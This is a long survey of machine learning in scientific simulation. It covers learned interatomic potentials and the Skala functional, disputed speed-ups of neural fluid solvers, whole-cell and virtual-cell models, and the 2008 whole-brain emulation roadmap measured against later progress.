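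Even so, models trained on the data may soon save as much computation as the data took to produce. Each DFT calculation in OMol25 gives the forces for one arrangement of atoms, which is what one simulation step needs. About 140 simulations of a nanosecond each, with femtosecond steps, would need as many force calculations as the whole dataset, and researchers around the world can easily run that many simulations. This count leaves out the computation used for training and ignores differences in the size of the systems.

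The medium UMA model has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. It contains several sets of weights and mixes them according to the elements, charge and spin present. Those properties don't change during a simulation, so the program can mix the weights once at the start. An update in March 2026 added a faster small model, UMA-S-1.2. *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator* (2026) also lists a new dataset for polymers, which OMol25 lacked. Large models no longer need a large cluster for training. *ILMlip* (November 2026) trained its materials models on 110.6 million structures using single graphics processors.

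Meta told Semafor, in *meta releases new data set ai model*, that UMA reaches the same result as DFT 10,000 times faster. The first small UMA model ran 16 steps a second for 1,000 atoms on one graphics processor, or 1.4 nanoseconds of simulated time a day. At this rate, simulating a millisecond would take about 2,000 years, compared with about 100 days for a classical force field on the first Anton. A learned potential needs less computation per step than DFT but just as many steps, whereas BioEmu generates shapes directly without simulating the steps.

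### Accuracy against DFT

Eastman and colleagues compared 15 potentials on 800 molecules and pairs of molecules, most of them in ten different shapes. Eastman also worked on OMol25, so the test is not entirely independent of it. They measured errors in the energy differences between shapes, taking DFT as the correct answer. The average error was 0.53 kcal/mol for the medium UMA model and 0.61 for the small one. Models trained on about a million calculations had errors between 1.7 and 3.7. All 15 did worse on charged molecules than on neutral ones.

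Adding an explicit physical formula for long-range electrical forces made little difference. Five of the models include one. Two otherwise similar models, one with the formula and one without, had errors of 1.96 and 1.95 kcal/mol. The formula might matter more in bigger systems, since the largest molecules in the test had only 110 atoms.

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the field needs more data, better data or better models. In Eastman and colleagues' test, accuracy improved strongly with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Levine and colleagues got clearly better results by training on all of OMol25 than on a random sample of 4 million structures. But *Atoms that Matter* (2026) argues that the largest materials datasets are 99% redundant, and that local chemistry can guide the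 choice of the remaining 1%. These findings are compatible if a carefully chosen sample covers rare atomic surroundings that a random one misses.

Some of UMA's errors come from information the network lacks. It receives the positions of the nuclei and the total charge and spin, but not where the electrons are. When Levine and colleagues tested the medium UMA model, its average error was 3.2 kcal/mol for the energy needed to add or remove an electron and 7.7 kcal/mol for changes of spin. Larger models reduced the spin errors by only about a quarter. Atoms also exchange information only within 6 Å, so a molecule that starts 7 Å from a catalyst's surface has no effect on it in the model. UMA-S-1.2 has largely corrected the energies of separated molecules in OMol25's own test, where the error fell from 4.5 to 0.7 kcal/mol.

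### Stability in long runs

Each step of a simulation starts from the result of the last, so a small error can lead to an arrangement unlike anything in the training data, where the next error is larger. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) tested five types of network on a cluster of 149 atoms, mainly cadmium and selenium. The networks took 6 to 65 milliseconds a step, compared with about 20 seconds for DFT. Low errors on held-out arrangements did not guarantee stability. Three of the five could not complete stable one-nanosecond runs, even after the researchers added training examples.

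*Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering* (2026) offers a statistical explanation. Suppose each collision between atoms has a small probability p of producing an arrangement from which the simulation can't recover. The chance of surviving n collisions is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np).

If p is one in a billion, a run with a million collisions avoids failure 99.9% of the time, but one with a billion does so only 37% of the time. Larger systems and longer runs both involve more collisions. In the paper's simulations of liquid copper, a potential trained on snapshots from DFT simulations eventually failed in every run of the larger-system test.

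Learned potentials can fail badly at simulating glassy materials. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *Melt-Quench Failures and Practical Solutions for Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, simulated melting a solid and cooling it quickly, the usual way to model a glass. Every general-purpose potential they tried produced a swollen structure with a density between 1 and 4 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 10.04 for the DFT-based reference. Accurate energies and forces were not enough, because the potentials also had to predict correctly how pressure changes with volume.

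Failed runs also reduce the computing time saved in practice. In *UniFFBench* (2025), general-purpose potentials differed fourfold in speed per step, but more than 53-fold once the comparison included how often they completed a simulation.

### Systematic errors and unfamiliar molecules

Several known errors don't average out. One is softening, in which the predicted energy rises too slowly as atoms leave their resting places, so the forces pulling them back are too weak. Training sets with mostly undisturbed structures encourage this, but OMat24 includes many strongly distorted ones. Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026), in *MLIP Detective*, built an AI agent that proposes physical reasons why a potential might fail and tests them with quick simulations. The agent found that MACE-MPA-0, a widely used potential, gave some molecules attached to a surface a higher energy than their separated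 fragments, and traced this error to a probable fault in the training data.

DFT calculations also differ from each other. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) points out that large DFT databases give different formation energies even with the same functional, because their other settings differ. It therefore compares each potential's error with the differences between databases. We may learn little about the network from an error smaller than those differences.

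*Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested whether networks could handle unfamiliar molecules by recombining chemical pieces from their training data. Most could extend a familiar chain reasonably well. They did much worse at joining, splitting or repeating fragments, and some energy errors were more than 1,000 times larger than on familiar molecules. Accuracy on familiar molecules poorly predicted accuracy on new ones. The benchmark covers only simple organic molecules, so it doesn't measure how often a model trained on all of OMol25 would fail in practice.

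### Better calculations as training data

A perfect copy of DFT would still repeat DFT's mistakes. The total error obeys

|E_model − E_true| ≤ |E_model − E_DFT| + |E_DFT − E_true|,

and more DFT data can reduce only the model's distance from DFT. How much this matters depends on the question. Luise and colleagues list the errors of ωB97M-V, the functional used for OMol25, against more accurate references. For differences between the shapes of amino acids, its average error is about 0.2 kcal/mol, so a potential that differs from DFT by 0.5 still has room to improve. For the energy needed to break molecules completely into atoms, the functional's own error is about 2.1.

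*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Atomistic Learning* (2025) notes that DFT has no systematic route to higher accuracy, whereas wavefunction methods do. But those methods are too expensive for large training sets. One way round this is to learn only a correction,

E ≈ E_DFT + Δ,

where a network predicts Δ from a smaller set of accurate calculations. The correction is usually smaller and smoother than the full energy, so it takes fewer examples to learn. *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (2025) applies this approach to liquid water. Another approach cuts small clusters out of a simulated liquid and calculates only those accurately. One such project used nearly 20,000 water clusters, though its authors checked the resulting model at only one temperature and density.

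### Skala: learning the unknown term in DFT

Microsoft's Skala applies learning to DFT itself. Luise and colleagues kept the known parts of the theory and used a network for the exchange-correlation functional:

E_xc = −C ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr.

The arrows mark electrons of opposite spin, and C is a known constant. When f equals 1, this is a standard formula for the exchange energy, derived for electrons spread evenly through space. The network predicts f at each point from the density there and elsewhere around the same atom. Conventional hybrid functionals capture such non-local effects with an extra quantum calculation, whose computing time grows as the fourth power of the system's size.

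The team trained Skala on about 400,000 energy differences from accurate wavefunction calculations. The first stage of training used fixed densities from an older functional. In a shorter second stage, Skala produced its own densities, as it must in real use. The network has only about 385,000 parameters, because the equations already account for most of the energy.

On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 chemical tests, Skala's weighted error was 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V, the best conventional functional in the comparison. The team had removed from the training data any molecule of more than two atoms that also appeared in the tests. Hybrid functionals took about three to six times as long as Skala to evaluate the exchange-correlation part. Skala also learned a physical rule that its designers had not built in. Electrons move faster when they avoid one another, so the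 contribution of this avoidance to the kinetic energy should be positive. In tests on several atoms, a version trained only on the energies needed to break molecules into atoms mostly violated this rule, but the version trained on all the data obeyed it.

Luise and colleagues propose using Skala to calculate training data for learned potentials, which would bring the accuracy of wavefunction methods to much larger systems. Skala is only modestly more accurate than ωB97M-V, so relabelling OMol25 today would probably raise the accuracy cap only a little. Skala should improve with more data, but so far its training data include little transition-metal chemistry.

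Outside tests suggest that Skala's accuracy extends to some problems it wasn't trained on. *Beyond the Ground State* (Trushin and Kühne, 2026) tested it on molecules whose electrons have absorbed energy. On 12 small molecules, its error for one common type of excitation averaged 0.17 electronvolts, or about 4 kcal/mol, compared with 0.41 to 0.51 electronvolts for three conventional functionals. It was less accurate than the hybrid PBE0 when the excitation moved charge across a molecule. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on crystals, although its training data contained only molecules and atoms. For 13 forms of ice, its error in the energy holding the crystal together averaged 1.16 kilojoules per mole, or about 0.3 kcal/mol. But in a separate test of ten solids, it consistently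 placed the atoms too close together.

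## Fluid flow and living cells: where the learned advantage is disputed

Weather forecasting is a problem of fluid flow, and learned models now beat the standard physics model on most measures. For other flows, such as water stirred in a box, researchers have reported networks a thousand or more times faster than conventional solvers, but most of these claims rest on unfair comparisons. The advantage is also disputed for living cells, where several elaborate learned models have done no better than simple addition or averaging.

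### What a learned flow solver replaces

Many test problems use a fluid that moves in two dimensions and obeys

∂ω/∂t + v·∇ω = ν∇²ω + f.

Here ω is the vorticity (a measure of how fast the fluid spins at each point), v is the velocity, ν is the viscosity, and f is a force that keeps stirring the fluid. The flow carries the spin along, and viscosity spreads it out.

A conventional solver stores ω on a grid of n × n points and moves it forward in small time steps. The fluid must cross no more than about one grid space per step, so a finer grid needs more steps. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, used a solver that took 128 steps per unit of time on a 64 × 64 grid and evaluated the equation four times per step. Their network replaced those 512 evaluations with a single pass.

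The network was a version of the Fourier neural operator, a common design in this field. Each of its four to six layers updates a field g by

g_new = g + σ(F⁻¹(R · F(g)) + local terms),

where F splits the field into waves of different lengths, R mixes the longer waves using learned numbers and discards the rest, and F⁻¹ turns the result back into a field. The local terms restore some fine detail, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. To predict further ahead, the network takes its own output as input, as GraphCast does, so its errors build up.

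### Weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how reliable the published speed-ups were. They searched the titles of papers published since 2016 by 258 researchers in the field, and added papers that cited two key works. Of the 358 candidates this produced, 82 used machine learning to solve a fluid equation and compared its speed with a standard method. Among those 82, 76 reported that the learned method was faster, four that it was slower, and two had mixed results.

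McGreivy and Hakim then applied two rules. A fair comparison must be made at equal accuracy or equal run time, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation. They judged that 60 of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. They emailed the papers' authors and changed several entries after hearing back.

The first rule matters because a conventional solver can always run faster at lower accuracy. In the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, the network took 0.005 seconds and the solver took 2.2 seconds, a ratio of 440. (This is the speed-up that Huang and colleagues reduced to about 1.5 by including training.) But the solver ran on a 256 × 256 grid and was more accurate than the network. If a 64 × 64 grid were enough to match the network's accuracy, the solver would need a sixteenth as many points and about a quarter as many steps.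 It would then take about 2.2/64 = 0.034 seconds, and the network would be only about 7 times faster.

McGreivy and Hakim compared the network with a different solver, a discontinuous Galerkin method. This method describes how the flow varies inside each grid cell, so it can use far fewer cells. Here a 7 × 7 grid was enough. The network on a graphics processor was 7 times faster than this solver on a laptop. The original paper had claimed a speedup of up to 1,000 times.

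Kochkov and colleagues, who later built NeuralGCM, made a comparison that satisfied the first rule but broke the second. They added a learned correction to a flow solver and reported that it ran 40 to 80 times faster than their baseline at equal accuracy. The baseline was a finite-volume method, which tracks what flows between neighbouring grid cells. For the smooth flow they tested, a pseudo-spectral method, which represents the fluid as a sum of waves, ran more than 80 times faster than that baseline on a graphics processor, and slightly faster than the learned method.

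McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the published comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver did better than the learned model in seven. The table shows five of the ten.

| Learned method | Published result | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, 2D flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Learned correction in a solver, 2D flow | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
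| DeepONet (another network design), substance carried along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| DeepONet trained with the equation, 1D flow | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Network for Poisson's equation, used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

They also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative results. Physics-informed neural networks, which learn by reducing how much their output violates the equation, are known to be slower than standard solvers on problems like these. Only 5 of the 60 papers that used them compared speeds in the abstract, while 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver did so.

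The review covers only papers available by April 2023, and its verdicts depend partly on two physicists' judgement of which solvers are efficient. It also excludes weather models and the averaged turbulence models that engineers use for cars and aircraft, which are applied to some of the most computationally demanding flow problems.

### Flow benchmarks since the review

In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024) agreed that fair comparison had been difficult and called for stronger benchmark problems. One of his papers was among the ten that McGreivy and Hakim re-examined.

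Benchmarks since then suggest that learned solvers help mainly when the conventional calculation requires a lot of computation. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) compares the time each method takes to produce one frame on the same graphics processor. The conventional solver was clearly faster in six of ten tasks, by up to 36 times, and the two methods were nearly equal in two more. The network was about 3 times faster in the other two, on a three-dimensional flow with many small steps per frame and on one that required repeated solving within each step. The conventional solvers ran at the resolution of the data, so they might have been faster still at a coarser resolution. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) coarsens the conventional solver until its accuracy matches the network's, and reports that many existing networks are then slower than the solver.

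Zhang and colleagues, who calculated break-even numbers for learned solvers, found one reason for the difference. On their textbook equations, coarsening the grid saved a great deal of time with little loss of accuracy. For flow past obstacles, coarsening it enough to run only 10% faster raised the error sharply, so there was no fast conventional alternative. The break-even number also fell when they made a problem harder by adding dimensions, running it for longer or making the flow less steady.

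Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their tests on fluid seeping through porous ground, refining the grid from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 raised the break-even number from about 30,000 to 900,000. The finer grid didn't make the network more accurate, because its error came from limited training data. A coarse solver could still match the network's accuracy, while the network needed more computation to train and run. Extra resolution therefore gives a network an advantage only if the conventional solver needs that resolution to reach the same accuracy.

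Huang and Stuart found that the learned models' advantage disappeared at high accuracy, even without counting the computation needed for training. For the two-dimensional flow described above, their networks ran about ten times faster than the solver at errors of around 1%. The solver had to take its many steps one after another, though it did not clearly do more arithmetic than the networks. In the porous-ground problem, doubling the training set from 4,000 to 8,000 examples reduced the error only from 0.56% to 0.49%, whereas the conventional solver could reduce its error further by using a finer grid.

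Huang and Stuart's third test was closer to industrial use. The network predicted the air pressure on a car's surface directly from the car's shape, without calculating the flow around it, with an average error of 12 to 13.5%. A conventional simulation that was stopped early had an error of about 12% and took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores. The two errors are relative to different reference simulations, so they are only roughly comparable. The network's worst predictions were much worse than its average, with the largest error on a tall car with strong pressure changes over the bonnet. An engineer can't easily check such a prediction against the equations, because the network doesn't predict the rest of the flow.

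Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers*, tested accuracy instead of speed. They fitted the unknown coefficients of a conventional solver to data and got errors 10 to 100 times smaller than those of three kinds of neural network, including on cases unlike the training data. But their solver already contained the right family of equations, so it had much less to learn.

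McGreivy and Hakim's main finding still holds for simple flows, where efficient solvers remain hard to beat, but not for all flows. Where the conventional calculation is slow and an error of a few per cent is acceptable, networks can be several times faster per prediction, and the time saved may make up for the time spent training them after a few thousand runs.

These problems lack a source of data better than the solver, whereas AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures and GraphCast from processed weather observations. In most flow benchmarks, a conventional solver produces both the training data and the correct answers, so a network can be faster than that solver but not more accurate. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) points out that a network can even score well by copying the solver's numerical errors. McGreivy and Hakim recommend public challenges modelled on CASP, with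 problems that standard methods can't yet solve or can solve only with great effort.

### Simulating a whole cell

Biologists have used the mechanistic approach to simulate even an entire bacterium. In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first such model, of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the model has 1,900 parameters taken from more than 900 publications, and nearly 3,000 pages of code.

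The model divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as metabolism, copying DNA and making proteins. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* explains that these share 16 variables describing the cell's state, including the number of copies of each molecule. In outline, the program computes

x(t + 1 second) = x(t) + Δ₁(x) + … + Δ₂₈(x),

where x is the shared state and each Δ is the change that one process makes in a second. The processes use different mathematics. Gene transcription, for example, involves random events. For metabolism, the program looks for the reaction rates that maximise growth while the cell uses up each intermediate chemical as fast as it makes it. That is an assumption about what the cell achieves, not a law governing its molecules, so even this model is only partly first-principles.

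*Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that the 128 cells Karr's team simulated matched measurements of doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression. Researchers have also used the model to look for smaller workable genomes, by deleting genes and seeing how the simulated cell behaves. But the model can only include the effects of genes whose function is known. *From cultured to uncultured genome sequences* explains that this approach was not feasible for most microbes, because the roles of many genes and the speeds of many reactions were unknown.

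Later work moved to JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a synthetic genome cut down to 493 genes, close to the fewest a cell needs. Even so, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* lists the functions of 91 of its 452 protein-coding genes as unclear. Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues took the cell's geometry from electron microscope images and simulated its reactions through a full cell cycle. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that the model broadly reproduced experimental findings and showed how the cell divides its energy between tasks such as growth and importing nutrients, and how imbalances slow RNA and protein production.

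A newer version follows the cell in three dimensions over time. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* uses the average of 50 of its simulations, in which the cell copies its DNA between minutes 5 and 50 and finishes dividing at minute 105. The copying time follows from one constant, the copying speed. At 100 base pairs a second, two copying points would need about 45 minutes to cover the 543,000 base pairs. Researchers originally measured that speed in a related bacterium, not in JCVI-syn3A.

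These models mostly count molecules and reactions, and don't calculate the forces between atoms. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues assembled a molecular model of all of JCVI-syn3A, using particles that each stand for several atoms, and presented it as a step towards simulating how the cell changes over time (*Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, 2023). A later model, in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, contains 7,193 proteins but has about half the real cell's diameter, and so about an eighth of its volume. It also leaves out small molecules for which no suitable force field exists.

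### Learned "virtual cells"

Learned models of cells mostly address the narrower question of how switching one gene on or off changes the activity of all the others. They are trained on data from Perturb-seq experiments, which alter a chosen gene in each of thousands of cells and count the RNA that each cell's genes produce. Human cells are far too complicated for a model like Karr's, but laboratories can run these experiments on a large scale.

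GEARS, an influential learned model, combines such data with a map of known relationships between genes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* describes training the model on experiments that altered 1,092 and 1,543 genes, then testing it on genes it had not seen altered. In the paper's comparison, GEARS did better than another neural network, a prediction of no change, and a method that passes effects along a network of genes. Researchers first trained later models, such as scGPT, on tens of millions of unaltered cells, hoping the models would learn general rules of gene activity.

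Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these pretrained models and two other networks with deliberately simple methods. None of the seven did better. For two genes altered together, one simple method just adds the separate effects:

y_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y₀ is a gene's normal activity. If the normal value is 10, altering A raises it to 12 and altering B lowers it to 7, the prediction for both is 9. This method can't represent any interaction between A and B, which is what a network should be able to learn. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) notes that all seven models still had larger errors.

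Addition is no help for a gene that nobody has altered before. For those cases, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model, which *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* writes as

X ≈ GWPᵀ + b.

X contains the activity of every gene after every alteration. G contains a short list of numbers describing each measured gene, P contains a similar list for each altered gene, and fitting produces W, the table that links G and P.

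Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer also beat the leading networks with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). *Systema* tests GEARS, scGPT and a third model on ten datasets and finds that averages of already altered cells predict about as well. The original single-gene test of GEARS did not include such an average as a baseline, so GEARS's apparent success partly reflects a weak comparison, as in fluid flow.

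Defenders of the learned models reply that the usual measures of error hide what the models have learned. Suppose an alteration changes the expression of 50 of 10,000 genes by one unit each. A prediction of no change has a mean absolute error of 50/10,000 = 0.005. A model that gets all 50 changes right but is off by 0.01 on every other gene has an error of about 0.01, twice as large, although a biologist would find it far more useful. This explains how a useful model can score badly, but it doesn't show that any given model is useful. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reviews benchmarks on both sides, including newer ones that use measures on which the pretrained models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

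### The Virtual Cell Challenge

AlphaFold's success partly inspired the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, to set up an annual competition to settle such questions. For the first competition, in 2025, the institute altered 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions for genes whose results it had withheld.

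Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three scores. One measured average error across all genes, and almost every model did worse on it than the baseline. The rules didn't penalise this further, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores. One of these tested whether a model identified the genes that changed significantly, and the other tested whether the predicted response to altering a gene was closer to the true response for that gene than to the responses for other altered genes.

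Teams could improve this last score by exaggerating their predictions. The distance between a prediction p, multiplied by a large number c, and a true response t is

Σ|c·pᵢ − tᵢ| = cΣ|pᵢ| − Σ sign(pᵢ)·tᵢ,

summed over all genes with a nonzero prediction. The first term on the right is the same whichever true response the prediction is compared with, so only the directions of the predicted changes affect the ranking. Getting those directions right still takes some biological knowledge, but a prediction can score well with sizes that are badly wrong.

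The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team reported that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three scores. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes a much simpler model that also ranked highly, and argues that the task was too easy. Altos Labs won a separate prize from Arc, for the best average rank on seven measures, with a network trained on about 7 million cells. The choice of measure therefore affected which kind of model won.

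The 2026 competition was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in six new cell types, three of them for the final ranking, and were shown only how those cells behaved when unaltered. Arc provided no training set, and it combined six measures to make any single one harder to exploit.

Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell contest in November with a model that drew on its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of gene-alteration experiments. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the winning score as 0.4399 and reports that all top seven teams used real experiments to find their answers. This suggests access to relevant experiments mattered at least as much as the design of the network. Illumina's model ranked first on Arc's combined score, but the ranking doesn't show whether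 the model is accurate enough to replace an experiment.

Models of cells lack both the clear target and the directly relevant data that helped models of proteins and weather. The Protein Data Bank records the atomic positions that AlphaFold predicts, and researchers broadly agree on how to measure the error. Forecasters can compare a predicted temperature with the next day's thermometer reading. A Perturb-seq experiment destroys each cell to read its RNA, so it can't show the same cell before and after a gene is altered. The RNA counts are noisy and cover only part of the cell's state. Responses also differ between cell types, and laboratories can't grow or alter many of them.

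## Whole-brain emulation: the 2008 roadmap and its results

Karr's team modelled a bacterium by describing its parts and computing how they change together. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom set out how researchers might do the same for a whole human brain. Their roadmap, which followed a two-day workshop in Oxford, contains assumptions, milestones and dates that we can now compare with eighteen years of research.

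### Scan, interpret, simulate

Under the roadmap's plan, a laboratory chemically preserves a dead brain, cuts it into very thin slices and images each slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images and estimates the values that determine how it behaves, such as the strength of each synapse. A computer runs the resulting model, which needs a simulated or robotic body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

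According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation mainly needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Its builders would not have to understand how the whole brain produces thought. If rhythms across the brain help to combine sights and sounds into one perception, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if its builders don't know about them. Researchers would still need some theory to decide which features of a neuron to scan and to test whether the emulation behaves properly.

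Besides scale separation, the plan assumes that researchers can accurately model the parts at whatever level turns out to be sufficient, that a practical computer can run the model, and that the brain will behave roughly normally with only a partial copy of the body attached. The roadmap proposes testing these assumptions on small animals first. Its milestones run from a worm, through an insect or snail that can learn, to a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately.

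They also thought that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success". Researchers can measure progress in scanning and computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that emulation still has no standard test of whether a model is faithful. They recommend building collections of benchmarks like those AI researchers use. Those benchmarks don't measure the distance to human-level intelligence, but they show which of two models performs better on a task.

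### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for a brain model. A level 1 model contains only broad mental functions, as early AI programs did, and a level 11 model tracks quantum interactions between molecules. Coarser models require more understanding of what the brain's regions do, while finer ones require more computing. The workshop's consensus was that an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6, although two participants thought it might have to include the states of protein complexes, at least at first.

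A level 4 model tracks when each neuron fires. In a common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a single voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input.

Each input raises the voltage V, which then decays exponentially towards its resting value with time constant τ. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a brief signal, called a spike, and V resets. Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, each input adds 10 millivolts, and τ is 20 milliseconds. Two inputs at the same moment raise V by 20 millivolts and cause a spike. If they arrive 20 milliseconds apart, only 3.7 millivolts of the first input remain when the second arrives, so V reaches 13.7 millivolts above rest and the neuron does not spike.

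Level 5 adds the electrical currents inside each neuron. The model divides the neuron into compartments, and in each one

C dV/dt = −Σ gᵢ(V − Eᵢ) + I.

Here C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, gᵢ measures how easily ion i (sodium, for example) passes through the membrane, and Eᵢ is the voltage at which that ion's flow stops. I is the current from synapses and neighbouring compartments. Further equations describe how channels in the membrane open and close as the voltage changes, so the model produces spikes without a separate rule for them. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley fitted the first equations of this kind to a squid's nerve fibre in 1952, and modellers must fit new constants for other kinds of neuron. Level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals, including the neurotransmitters that carry signals across synapses.

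### The computing forecast

To estimate the computing needed, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts by the operations each part requires. For level 5 they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step, and 10,000 steps a second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second.

They then calculated when a given sum would buy that much computing. The earlier dates in the table assume that performance per dollar rises tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers. The later dates assume 6.4 years, the rate for ordinary computers. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million brings the dates forward by 11.1 years at the faster rate and 19.1 years at the slower one.

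| Level | Operations per second | Year for $1 million | Year for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 5: electrical currents | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 | 2022 or 2049 |
| 6: chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 | 2033 or 2068 |

The roadmap concludes that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. (The inputs it lists for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the total in its table, but a factor of ten moves the dates by only about four to six years.)

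For level 4, the later forecast, 2023 on a billion-dollar budget, has held up well. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the supercomputer El Capitan exceeded 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024, and that such machines typically cost about $600 million. The earlier date of 2008 was never realistic, since Roadrunner, a leading supercomputer of that year that the roadmap itself mentions, reached only 1.7 × 10¹⁵.

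It is harder to judge whether the computers of 2026 are powerful enough for level 5, because nobody knows how many compartments a model needs per neuron. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, such as the first version of xAI's Colossus, can in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second at the lower precision common in AI. Companies have since built larger clusters, but the roadmap's total of 10²² would take about ten million H100s. That total assumes roughly 10,000 compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that with five per neuron, a human brain model would fit on a cluster comparable to Colossus, but they warn that a realistic model might need hundreds.

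Sandberg and Bostrom thought limited computing power and limited money for scanning were most likely to hold emulation back. For small animals, computing is no longer the obstacle, because a single graphics processor can run a simple model of every neuron in a fly. Modellers mainly lack the data to set the models' parameters.

### Recording living brains

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires, so researchers also record from living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the information such recordings capture per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Even so, nobody has simultaneously recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

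The most complete recordings of brain activity cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. They use calcium imaging, in which genetically modified neurons glow when they are active. The microscopes often take only one to 30 images a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes in many neurons. Electrodes can detect single spikes but usually record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons.

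Recording neural activity gets harder as brains get larger. Schons calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that sampling all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second. The best optical recordings capture about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse brain. In humans, one probe inserted during surgery has recorded about 100 neurons at once, and such sessions typically last 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

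Anyone emulating a mammal would therefore have to use dead tissue to work out how most of its neurons behave. Some evidence suggests this can work. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the tissue with an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. But a neuron has many other properties, and electron microscope images show little about the proteins that determine them.

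### Wiring maps and their cost

Researchers have made more progress on wiring. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse in a nervous system, for the worm *C. elegans*. It cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost in recent zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron. Complete maps now exist for about ten worms and for the brains of adult male and female fruit flies.

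Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A human sample of similar size produced 1.4 petabytes of images. Software traces the neurons, but it sometimes splits one into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct these errors. This proofreading takes about 20 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours for a mouse neuron. The original release of the human sample included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

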